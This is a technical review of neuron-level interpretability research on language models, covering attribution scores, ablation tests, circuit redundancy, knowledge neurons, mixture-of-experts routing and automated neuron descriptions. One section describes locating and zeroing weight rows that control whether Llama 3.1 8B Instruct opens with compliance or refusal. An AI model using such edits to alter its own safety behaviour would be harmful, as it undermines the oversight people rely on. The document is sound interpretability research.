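Training the mask to reproduce the full model's output probabilities, including its mistakes, would reduce the incentive to leave out neurons that oppose the right answer, because leaving them out would increase the error. Edge pruning, an earlier method that masks connections, originally did this. But if two neurons do the same job, the mask needs to keep only one, and different training runs could keep different ones. Measuring completeness would reveal the omission, because ablating the circuit would leave the second neuron in place and preserve much of the behaviour.

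## Do high-scoring neurons cause the behaviour attributed to them?

An attribution score predicts what would happen if a neuron changed, so researchers can test it directly by changing the high-scoring neurons and observing the model's behaviour. A set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without them. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers keep those neurons active and ablate the others under study. It is unique if no other set would work as well. Completeness measures necessity and faithfulness measures sufficiency, but neither tests uniqueness.

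Suppose a model gives the right answer whenever neuron A or neuron B is active. Each neuron is sufficient but not necessary, so ablating one at a time would miss both, even though the model needs at least one of them. If the model instead needs A and B together, each is necessary but not sufficient. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how often single ablations miss backup attention heads on the names task in GPT-2 small. It compared rankings of heads by AUC, the chance that a ranking places a real backup head above another head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the value that replaced the head's output. A ranking that took other ablations into account scored 0.94 to 0.97.

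Neurons that correlate with a behaviour can also differ from those that cause it. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) looked for the neuron responsible for retrieving facts about computer networks. Interventions and a ranking by correlation identified the same neuron in only one of five models.

### Zeroing rows of the weights

Eswar and colleagues tested rankings by setting rows of a model's weight matrices to zero. In a gated MLP, zeroing row *j* of either the gate matrix or the up-projection makes one factor of *h<sub>j</sub>* zero, so it has the same effect as zero-ablating neuron *j* on every token. Of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,376,256 rows, two thirds belong to those two matrices. The remaining rows belong to attention and the down-projection, so they aren't neurons in the sense used here.

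The audit covered five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Eswar and colleagues zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% of rows and measured perplexity on ordinary text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If a ranking is right, zeroing its lowest rows should raise perplexity only slightly. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, along with the correlation between rankings from 8 and 128 text samples, which measures stability.

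| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Weight size | – | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 |
| Weight size × input size | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Activation size | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| LRP and IG combined | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 |

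Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that considered them all equally likely would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Every ranking without attribution left the model worse than that. The attribution rankings did far better, but the rows they ranked lowest still mattered. With IG, zeroing those rows reduced average accuracy on eight standard tests from 67% to 38%, compared with about 30% for a ruined model. Zeroing only 10% of the rows reduced it to 58%.

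The two most stable rankings were therefore among the least valid. A row's typical weights and activations hardly depend on which texts a researcher samples, so a ranking based on them will be stable whether or not it reflects which rows the model depends on. But a less stable ranking isn't necessarily more valid, since IG was both more stable than LRP and better at finding rows that could be removed with little harm to the model.

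The column for the lowest 30% is more informative than the gap between the last two columns. Eswar and colleagues prefer to judge a ranking by that gap, which favours LRP, but every figure in the last column is worse than guessing, so the gap mostly compares models that no longer work.

A control zeroed as many rows in each layer as the real ranking did, but chose the rows at random. Switching to random rows raised perplexity from 98 to 1,301 for IG, so IG's choice of rows within layers matters. For LRP, it lowered perplexity from 830 to 459. Removing random rows from the same layers did less damage than removing LRP's rows, which suggests that LRP's advantage in this test came from choosing the right layers.

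### Two sets of rows that produce refusals

In the second half of the audit, Eswar and colleagues tested whether attribution can find the rows responsible for a particular behaviour. They scored each row by how much it favoured opening words such as "Sure" over those that begin a refusal, and compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. They subtracted a penalty for rows that matter to language in general, then zeroed the highest-scoring rows.

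In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this raised the refusal rate for prompts about hate and crime to 82–95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. With LRP, the edited model refused 81% of the hate prompts and 93% of the crime prompts, compared with 27% and 26% when the researchers zeroed random rows in the same layers.

Eswar and colleagues call these rows sufficient because zeroing them is enough to produce refusals. Sufficiency as defined above would mean keeping the rows and removing others, which they didn't test. They don't claim that the rows are necessary or unique.

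The LRP ranking avoids rows that matter for language in general, but the random control doesn't, so zeroing random rows might fail to produce refusals because it damages the model. This is most likely for medical prompts, where the edit zeroed 10% of all rows. LRP-selected rows produced refusals on 77% of these prompts and random rows on 0.3%, but the random figure would also be low if the damaged model produced gibberish. The hate and crime edits are better evidence because they needed only 2% of rows. However, they also raised refusals from 30% to between 57% and 88% on a separate test of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

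LRP and IG both produced refusals, but their top 1% of rows had a Jaccard index of only 0.03 to 0.06. In Llama 3.1 8B, this means the two sets of 13,763 rows shared roughly 800 to 1,560. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, with many different sets of rows able to produce it. This is plausible, but the shared rows might account for most of the effect, which one could test by zeroing only those. The two sets might also overlap more in neurons than in rows, because each neuron has both a gate row and an up-projection row. If one method chose the gate rows and the other chose the up-projection rows of the same neurons, the sets would share no rows, yet zeroing either would switch off the same neurons.

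### Six neurons for words after "an"

Shilov and colleagues tested neurons in both directions. As described earlier, they used gradient times activation to find groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that often score highly together. For a group *C* and a set of layers *S*, they compared the model's normal next-token predictions *p* with its predictions under three ablations:

$$\text{necessity} = D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{-C}), \qquad \text{layer necessity} = D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{-S}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{C|S})$$

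The first test zeroes the group, the second zeroes all the MLP neurons in those layers, and the third zeroes all of them except the group. As before, a few neurons that score highly on many prompts stay active in the last two tests. The KL divergence must be at least 0.7 in the first two tests and at most 0.2 in the third. If the model were certain of the next token, a KL divergence of 0.7 would mean that the token's probability had fallen to 50%, and 0.2 would mean 82%. The second test is needed because any group would look sufficient in layers that don't affect the prediction.

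One group has six neurons, spread over six layers between layers 2 and 14, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", at 75%. Without the six neurons, it is "crucial". Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts that end in "an", chosen whether or not the group had passed on them:

| Ablation in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
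|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all neurons except four that are always active | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and those four | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, so this is strong evidence that a very small group can be necessary and sufficient within its layers. Removing the six alone did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons, perhaps because the other neurons make the wrong words more likely when nothing counteracts them.

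The individual neurons matter much less than the group. On 100 prompts where the group had passed, Shilov and colleagues kept each subset of the six neurons and ablated the rest of the six layers. Removing any one neuron left the average KL divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six. Keeping only the neuron in layer 14 gave 0.68, and adding the one in layer 5 reduced it to 0.07. This pair therefore performs nearly as well as all six, and several other pairs come close. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

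Another method gives the scores some support. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, had used it to find neurons in layer 18 that do arithmetic. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 addition neurons and 14 of the 15 weekday neurons that the team had found, while 40 neurons chosen at random would usually include none.

### What "explained" means

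Groups of up to 128 neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of held-out prompts. The share fell to 8.7% when a single group had to pass in at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for at least twelve layers. The shuffled groups described earlier reached about 3% in a smaller version of the experiment.

These prompts are called "explained" even though most of the model keeps working normally, including the attention heads, the MLPs in other layers and everything at earlier tokens. Shilov and colleagues also tested every run of consecutive entries in a group's list of layers, so a group with neurons in 15 layers has 120 chances to pass.

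Passing the tests also doesn't show what a group computes. Shilov and colleagues had another language model describe the groups, and they warn that its labels may be inaccurate or too broad. Of the explained prompts, 31% involve common phrases and only 3% involve retrieval or computation, according to those labels. The other 90% of prompts are unexplained, and small groups may not exist for them or the search may have missed them.

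### Whether other neurons would do as well

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of groups of 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. When Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step alone, where the answer is "France", the model came to prefer "France" to "Paris". The same kind of change occurred in 28 of 32 cases, and never with random neurons.

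Changing the answer rarely required the full group. In the 28 successful cases, the smallest subset that changed the answer had one to eight neurons. In 17 of these cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This was true in 13 of the 15 cases where the original answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more.

Simple addition could produce this pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's margin by 1. If the margin is 2.5, any three neurons can overturn the answer, so the group contains four separate sets that can each do so. If the margin is 7, any two sets that overturn the answer must share a neuron. In Yavuz's experiments, adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets fairly well. The separate subsets may therefore be parts of one summed effect rather than duplicate mechanisms.

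More general results also suggest that the circuit behind a behaviour need not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed, and found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and there are about 10<sup>757</sup> ways to choose 200 of them. With that many possible sets, many will add up to almost the same output. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, the small differences between their outputs won't change the prediction.

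The proof shows that such circuits exist, not that the model uses all of them. Sometimes the redundancy is real. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work on Llama 2 7B in which several pathways wrote the answer at the same time. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the different circuits it obtained under reasonable analytic choices were not functionally interchangeable.

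### Do knowledge neurons store knowledge?

Dai and colleagues linked each fact to about four "knowledge neurons". Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Zeroing the second neuron made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely.

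Niu and colleagues argue that finding a few neurons for a fact is not evidence of a special store for facts, because the same search located grammar about as precisely and in the same upper layers. They also argue that editing the neurons usually had too little effect to change the model's choice. Editing the grammar neurons overturned at most 5.2% of choices. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time.

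They also found that the plural neuron supports "scattered", a word that often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require one. They conclude that the neurons follow patterns of word co-occurrence, which don't amount to knowledge. The evidence is good that the neurons are not necessary for most answers, but it is weaker on whether they store facts, since a model could store a fact in many neurons and lose little when a few are missing.

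*Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further and argues that these neurons direct information without storing it. It repeated the search in one layer of a model for 20 factual prompts, and the same eight neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. If the neurons stored separate facts, the top 20 should vary more between prompts. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points, although positive IG scores predict a fall. The ranking may have ignored the signs of the scores, or the neurons may have a different effect together than separately. Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap between the neurons for unrelated facts in BERT, so the result may not apply to their neurons.

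In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence that some neurons are tied to particular subjects. They looked for a single neuron for each of 200 well-known people and places. Without using gradients, they chose the neuron whose activation was highest and most consistent across prompts about the subject, relative to ordinary text.

In Qwen2.5 7B, multiplying the activation of the "Obama" neuron by −3 lowered a measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. A similar test succeeded for 131 of the 200 neurons. Yona and colleagues then replaced the subject's name with "X", gave it an average internal vector, and activated the subject's neuron. The correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63% of the questions it could normally answer, compared with 1.8% when they activated another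 subject's neuron.

The control with the wrong neuron makes this much more convincing than suppression alone. But a multiplier of −3 does more than remove a neuron, and Yona and colleagues chose the activation strength separately for each subject. The results were also weaker in the other six models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Even in Qwen, the neuron seems to identify the subject, and the facts about that subject could be stored elsewhere. This would fit much of what Niu and colleagues found.

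### Is ablation a fair test?

The measured effect of a neuron can depend on what value replaces its activation. In another experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons that help Qwen3 0.6B answer multiple-choice questions about capitals. Zeroing them lowered the margin of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also held on new questions. But replacing the activations with values from other capital questions had no measurable effect. A typical activation had a magnitude of about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.1 between questions, so the neurons supplied a nearly constant signal. The model needed this signal, but there was no sign that it carried information about any particular capital.

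Zeroing an activation can also push a model outside its normal range. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists several alternatives, including optimal ablation, which replaces an activation with whichever constant harms the model least. This would remove most of the effect of a constant signal, but it also helps the model somewhat.

Eswar and colleagues argue that their comparison avoids the problem because zeroing the highest-ranked rows and zeroing the lowest-ranked rows cause the same general disruption, so subtracting one result from the other cancels it. This works only if the two disruptions are equal. If the highest-ranked rows have larger activations, zeroing them moves the model further from its normal state, which could account for part of the difference.

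Ablation can also mislead when the model performs well afterwards. The forum post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* examined small two-layer models trained to have mostly zero weights. It used learned masks that kept only a few internal units and zeroed the rest. This is a variant of the method from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which uses mean ablation instead of zeroing.

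One test used pruning to find a circuit for a nonsense rule, which was to predict "when" after a sentence with a female name and "is" after one with a male name. A circuit of about 30 units followed the rule with over 95% accuracy, although there was no reason to expect the full model to follow it. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 units. Pruning had created a new behaviour by selecting units whose combined output happened to fit the rule.

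Another task was to choose "him" or "her" in sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged". In the sentences used for pruning, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name. The full model wasn't using this shortcut, because it was right 81% of the time when the genders matched, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong on those sentences. Some units also changed roles, such as one that responded to male names in the full model and female names in the pruned one.

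Normalisation makes this easier. Suppose the full model's final residual-stream vector has a length of 10, with 2 units pointing towards the right answer. Dividing by the length gives 0.2. If pruning leaves a vector of length 2 with 1 unit pointing that way, dividing gives 0.5. The circuit contributes half as much towards the answer as the full model, but favours it more strongly after normalisation. Keeping the full model's divisors led to much larger circuits, but didn't consistently make them behave more like the full model on new sentences.

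A commenter suggested a stricter test, in which an opponent tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded units to ablate. A circuit that works only with a lucky combination of ablated units should then fail. The commenter suspected that recent work on neurons has the same problem but hadn't checked.

Learned masks are more likely than gradient scores to select a combination of neurons that works only by luck, because they are trained to get the desired result in the ablated model. Shilov and colleagues found their groups using scores from the intact model, which makes this less likely, but they still accepted groups based on how the model behaved under ablation.

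### Flattening a neuron's output weights

A different approach keeps the neuron and removes only the differences in size among its output weights. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) take a neuron's column of the down-projection and replace the size of each entry with the average size of the column's entries, keeping the signs. For example, (0.9, −0.1, 0.2, −0.4) becomes (0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4). Empirical margin sensitivity (EMS) is the average amount by which this lowers the right answer's logit relative to that of the strongest wrong answer.

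Flattening doesn't directly alter the neuron's activation, and it changes the neuron's output less than zero ablation does. Shreyas and colleagues aim to separate the effect of a neuron's tuning from that of its mere presence, but they only partly succeed. If a column's entries follow a normal distribution, the flattened column keeps about 64% (2/π) of the original vector and adds a new component at right angles to it. A neuron could therefore have a positive EMS just because flattening weakened it by about a third. Shrinking the original column to 64% of its length would be a useful control.

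Shreyas and colleagues applied the method to four general models and six versions trained further on medicine. They used a gradient-based estimate to select 256 neurons per layer, then narrowed these down by measuring the effects of interventions. In MedGemma, 66 of the 8,704 candidates passed the final test, which required an EMS at least two standard deviations above the average for random neurons. The test is strict, but the result suggests that few high-scoring neurons have clearly unusual effects on their own. The researchers calculate that up to 18–27% of the neurons selected in the medical models could still be false positives.

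Mean ablation of the selected neurons lowered accuracy on MedQA, the exam used to find them, by 6 to 28 percentage points. The largest fall was in AlphaMed-8B, from 71.3% to 42.9%. Shreyas and colleagues didn't ablate random sets of neurons for comparison, so these falls could reflect general damage to the models. But general damage should also have lowered AlphaMed-8B's scores on other tests, and its accuracy stayed at 85.0% on a similar medical exam and rose slightly on a third test.

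EMS and accuracy don't always agree. In two models, flattening the selected neurons increased the right answer's margin on that third test, so their tuning seemed harmful there. But ablating the neurons didn't make the models more accurate, perhaps because the selected sets also included neurons that help on that test.

### Controls for a convincing test

Suppose a researcher has 12 high-scoring neurons and wants to show that they make a model choose "are" after a plural subject. The researcher should fix the group and all settings in advance, use sentences from new templates, and then:

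1. Ablate many random groups with the same number of neurons in each layer, matched for activation size and for how much they matter to ordinary text. If the random groups matter less to the model in general, almost any selected group will look special.
2. Replace the activations with values from other plural sentences, and separately with values from singular ones. Neurons that carry number should have little effect in the first case and a large effect in the second. If only zeroing has an effect, they probably supply a constant.
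3. Keep only the 12 neurons in their layers, and check that removing all the neurons there breaks the behaviour. Repeat the test with different subsets of the other neurons ablated, in case the result depends on one particular combination.
4. Test all 4,096 subsets of the group to find out which neurons it needs. A group of 20 has more than a million subsets, so a sample would have to do.
5. Exclude the 12 neurons, run the selection again, and test the new group in the same way. If it does as well, the first group isn't unique.
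6. Measure unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic or choosing between "he" and "she", to detect general damage.
7. If the neurons came from a learned mask, train another mask on a nonsense rule, such as "are" after names that start with a vowel. If a group of similar size can follow that rule, good performance by the original group is weak evidence that the model works that way.

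## How far can neuron-level explanations be trusted in very large models?

Most of the experiments described so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but the largest models are many times that size. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) searched 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for neurons that the whole model depends on. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested gradient-based predictions in models with 26 and 35 billion parameters, which process each token with only a few of their many "expert" networks. Even an accurate score explains nothing until someone works out what the neuron does. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated that step for a model with 8 billion parameters and repeated the analysis on one with 32 billion.

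### What researchers have tested at each size

In the table, M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters.

| Study | Model sizes | Units scored | Check against interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | 70M–7B | Whole MLP and attention outputs | Yes, one component at a time |
| Arora and colleagues, agreement circuits | 2B–9B | Neurons | Yes, for whole circuits |
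| Kramár and colleagues | 410M–12B | Neurons and attention components | Yes, one component at a time |
| Onami and colleagues | 4B–20B | Neurons and other coordinates | Yes, for thousands together |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9B–32B | Neurons | Yes, one neuron at a time |
| Arora and colleagues, *ADAG* | 8B and 32B | Groups of neurons | Yes, one group at a time |
| Xu and colleagues | 26B and 35B | Whole experts | Yes, one to three experts at a time |
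| Zhao and colleagues | 0.1B–70B | Randomly chosen neurons | Yes, one neuron at a time |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.5B–72B | Mostly coordinates of MLP outputs | Yes, for the top-ranked units together |

Only Zhao and colleagues compared gradients with single-neuron interventions in a model above 32 billion parameters, and they picked the neurons at random. None of these studies tested the highest-scoring neurons for a particular behaviour at that size, and none used a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

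### Do gradients get noisier as models grow?

There is little direct evidence that gradient noise gets worse in very large models. Arora and colleagues say that integrated gradients (IG) is noisy on deep models, citing a 2024 paper by Makino and colleagues. But that claim is about one method and about depth, and their own experiments don't measure how noise changes with model size. The work on shattered gradients varied depth, but mainly in plain feed-forward networks, and it found that connections like those in a transformer reduce the problem.

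A model's depth is also not proportional to its size. GPT-2 large has 36 layers and fewer than a billion parameters, while Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, about four times as many as the 8B model, but about 50 times as many parameters.

Comparisons within model families are the closest thing to a test of how size affects accuracy. For MLP outputs, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP's accuracy fell only slightly with size in the GPT-2 and Pythia families, but its correlation with measured effects dropped from 0.98 in the smaller Qwen2 model to 0.62 in the larger one. Depth is unlikely to explain the large drop, since the two Qwen2 models have 24 and 28 layers. Ordinary attribution patching showed no consistent trend with size.

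Other results suggest that the task matters more than model size. Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching had about the same error on the names task in GPT-2 as in the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, but the error in Llama more than doubled on factual questions. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the only model with many nonlinear neurons had 7 billion parameters, while the largest model had 70 billion.

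A proper test would change one property at a time. The Pythia family would suit this, because its 1B and 1.4B models have the same width but 16 and 24 layers, and its 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers but differ in width.

### More neurons to check

Size does make exhaustive checking impractical. The 2.7 billion neurons that Kramár and colleagues count for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B are about 2.6 million neurons at 1,024 positions each. At 1,000 runs per second, patching them all would take a month. (The figure illustrates the cost, since the models in their published experiments had at most 12 billion parameters.)

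The computation needed to test every neuron grows faster than the model, because a larger model has more neurons and each run takes more computation. Llama 3.1 405B has about 15 times as many neurons as the 8B model, and each run takes roughly 50 times as much computation, so testing every neuron would take more than 700 times as much. Testing a random sample of 9,600 neurons in each model would take only about 50 times as much computation in the larger one, and would estimate the average error about as precisely in both.

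The risk of selecting neurons by chance also grows with model size, but slowly. With 458,752 neurons, Bonferroni's correction requires a mean score at least 5.3 standard errors from zero, and with the 6.7 million neurons in the 405B model, it requires about 5.8. The number of prompts needed grows with the square of this threshold, so a researcher would need only about a fifth more prompts to keep the same protection against false positives.

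### Three units that break a 72-billion-parameter model

Qin and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would ruin a model. They took one 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added random noise to the vectors that represent its tokens, and repeated this 100 times. They ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then set the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

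In most of the models, ten or fewer units were enough:

| Model | Units set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1,760,000 |
| Gemma 7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 10.9 | 1,480,000 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3,860,000 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

Perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma 7B, although the paper's abstract links that rise to a 72-billion-parameter model. In the 72B model, it rose by a factor of about 2,200, which is still a complete collapse. Accuracy on all seven benchmarks fell to zero in three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters. The number of units shows no clear relationship with model size.

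Most of these units aren't neurons in the sense used here. Qin and colleagues found them mainly in the down-projection, whose outputs are coordinates of the MLP output. Their count of 1.1 billion neurons in the 72B model is hundreds of times the 2.6 million in the similarly sized Chinchilla, so it must include many units that aren't neurons in this sense.

Qin and colleagues report that the model collapses sharply once the whole critical set is removed, and that removing any one of the units does little. But the curves they present for the second claim come from removing units cumulatively. If the third-ranked unit could break the model alone, the search would still return a set of three and show a sudden jump at the third. Removing each unit separately, and each pair, would show whether all three are needed. The search would also return unneeded units whenever they ranked above an essential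 one, which may be why it found 45 in Qwen2.5 32B.

The same units came up for different texts and languages, which Qin and colleagues treat as a sign of robustness. But the noise is probably much larger than the token vectors, so the text may hardly affect the ranking.

In the three largest models, Qin and colleagues also ranked units by the size of the perplexity gradient and removed up to 1,000 of them. Perplexity rose only modestly and soon levelled off, while removing units ranked by activation size did more damage. Ranking by gradient size therefore missed the units that these models most depend on. We would expect this if those units have very large activations, because setting them to zero is too big a change for a local slope to predict. Qin and colleagues didn't test gradient times activation, which might have ranked those units higher.

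A unit whose removal leaves the model unable to produce text doesn't explain any particular behaviour. Removing it would destroy the model's preference for "are" after "The parents", so it would look necessary for subject-verb agreement. But it would look equally necessary for arithmetic, state capitals and refusals, because the model would fail those tests too. To explain why the model produces "are" instead of "is", a researcher needs neurons whose removal changes that output and leaves the rest of the model working.

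### When the model chooses its own neurons

Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, which replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the layer uses only those with the highest scores. The Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model, for example, has 40 layers with 256 experts each and 512 neurons per expert, for a total of 5.2 million neurons, nearly as many as in Llama 3.1 405B. The router selects eight experts per token, so only about 3% of these neurons are active for any given token.

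Expert routing makes a neuron's score harder to interpret. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on "The parents", but the router doesn't select its expert on "The parent". The neuron then contributes nothing on the second prompt, so attribution patching has to treat its activation there as zero. The difference of 2.0 reflects routing as well as the neuron's own response to the plural.

Routing also causes errors that gradients miss. Suppose a later layer selects one of two experts, with router scores of 1.00 for expert A and 0.98 for expert B. Expert A raises the metric by 0.5, while expert B would lower it by 0.3. If patching an earlier neuron lowers A's score by 0.03, the router switches to B and the metric falls by 0.8. The gradient is computed with A selected, so it predicts almost no change. IG doesn't help, because the gradients it averages are close to zero before and after the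 switch and don't include the jump.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, had already argued that attribution methods for ordinary models miss the interaction between routing and experts. Xu and colleagues measured how much error this omission causes. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B on 158 multiple-choice questions. At the last token of each question, they replaced a selected expert with an unselected one in up to three layers. They then measured how much the logit difference between two answers changed, and compared that change with several predictions.

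The best gradient-based prediction was the five-step version of Zhang and Wang's correction. On a subset of 24 questions, Xu and colleagues repeated the interventions while forcing the later layers to keep their original experts:

| Model | Average error, experts free to change | Average error, later experts fixed | Share of the average effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0.0553 | 0.0002 | 91% |
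| Gemma 4 | 0.1215 | 0.0014 | 93% |

Nearly all the error therefore came from later switches between experts. Using 20 steps instead of 5 reduced the error in Qwen3.6 only from 0.05692 to 0.05691. The results also suggest that gradient-based estimates can be very accurate in a model with 35 billion parameters, provided the routing stays the same.

Xu and colleagues reduced the error by estimating what each switch would add, using the outputs of the experts the router hadn't selected. Across three sets of questions, their method was 60–63% more accurate than the five-step correction in Qwen3.6 and 22–47% more accurate in Gemma 4. It was also better at finding the five most influential of 32 combinations of replacements. In Qwen3.6, it found 79% of them, compared with 63% for the five-step correction and 54% for attribution patching. But it takes more computation than running the edited model,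 so it isn't yet a useful shortcut.

These experiments replaced whole experts, each with hundreds of neurons. Changing one neuron moves the later router scores less, so it should cause fewer switches, but nobody has measured how many. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score for single neurons in MoE models, which divides the increase in log probability among them. If this score ignores later layers, as Yu and Ananiadou's similar score does, it also misses later switches.

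One could avoid the problem by freezing the routing while computing scores. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports that IG scores in an MoE model don't add up to the change in output when the router selects experts again at each step. Freezing the selection almost removed the discrepancy in some architectures but not in others. Frozen scores also estimate what a neuron would do if the model kept using the same experts, while anyone who plans to edit the model needs to know what happens when the experts can change.

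Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models may be easier to interpret in other ways, such as by tracing behavior to whole experts. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) traced part of Qwen3-30B-A3B's factual recall to one expert in layer 44, and the effect held on new prompts. The same search in Mixtral found no such expert. This may be because Qwen3 has 128 experts per layer and Mixtral has 8, and smaller experts may have narrower roles, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

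### How a language model describes a neuron

After finding an important neuron, researchers still have to work out what it responds to and what it does. Most automatic descriptions follow a procedure that OpenAI researchers published in 2023. One language model, the explainer, reads texts in which the tokens that activate the neuron most are highlighted, and writes a short description. Another model, the simulator, reads the description and the same texts without highlights, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The description's grade is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

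In 2024, Dami Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce trained an explainer and a simulator for this purpose and described the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron, they generated 20 descriptions and kept the one with the highest grade. This selection can exaggerate the grade. If all 20 descriptions had a true correlation of 0.5 and the grades had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest grade would average about 0.69. Grading the chosen description again on new texts would correct this.

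A description of this kind covers when a neuron is active, but not how it affects the output. As a result, a neuron important for subject-verb agreement had a description about a Portuguese verb. Arora and colleagues also point out that looking only at the tokens near an activation peak can mislead. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a typical neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

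Their system, ADAG, therefore describes a neuron's causes and effects. It uses gradients to estimate how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered each of the top five logits. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. Suppose two neurons have a similarity of 0.9 in the tokens they respond to but −0.6 in their effects on the logits. A plain average would be 0.15, suggesting slight similarity. ADAG sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean, which is 0, so this score gives no basis for grouping them.

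For each group of neurons, ADAG writes and grades one description of the inputs and another of the effects on the output. Arora and colleagues compared these with a human expert's descriptions for eight groups that researchers had chosen by hand. On average, ADAG's input descriptions scored 0.77 and the expert's 0.78. For outputs, ADAG scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. However, ADAG kept the best of 20 attempts, and the expert apparently had only one. The same language model wrote and graded ADAG's output descriptions, so the grades may favour wording that this model can easily interpret.

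### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known test of such explanations is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could have memorised the answer, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. Anthropic researchers found evidence for the two-step route in two of the company's models, using learned features instead of neurons.

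Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used RelP to score every neuron and kept those that contributed at least 0.5% of the total of the top five logits, after excluding 12 neurons by hand. This left 257. They then read the automatic descriptions and picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful ones, which they sorted into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Example of what a neuron responds to or promotes |
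|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital" in several languages |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | "is" in sentences about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

To test the groups, they multiplied the activations in each by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "State". The new answers fitted the groups' supposed roles. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

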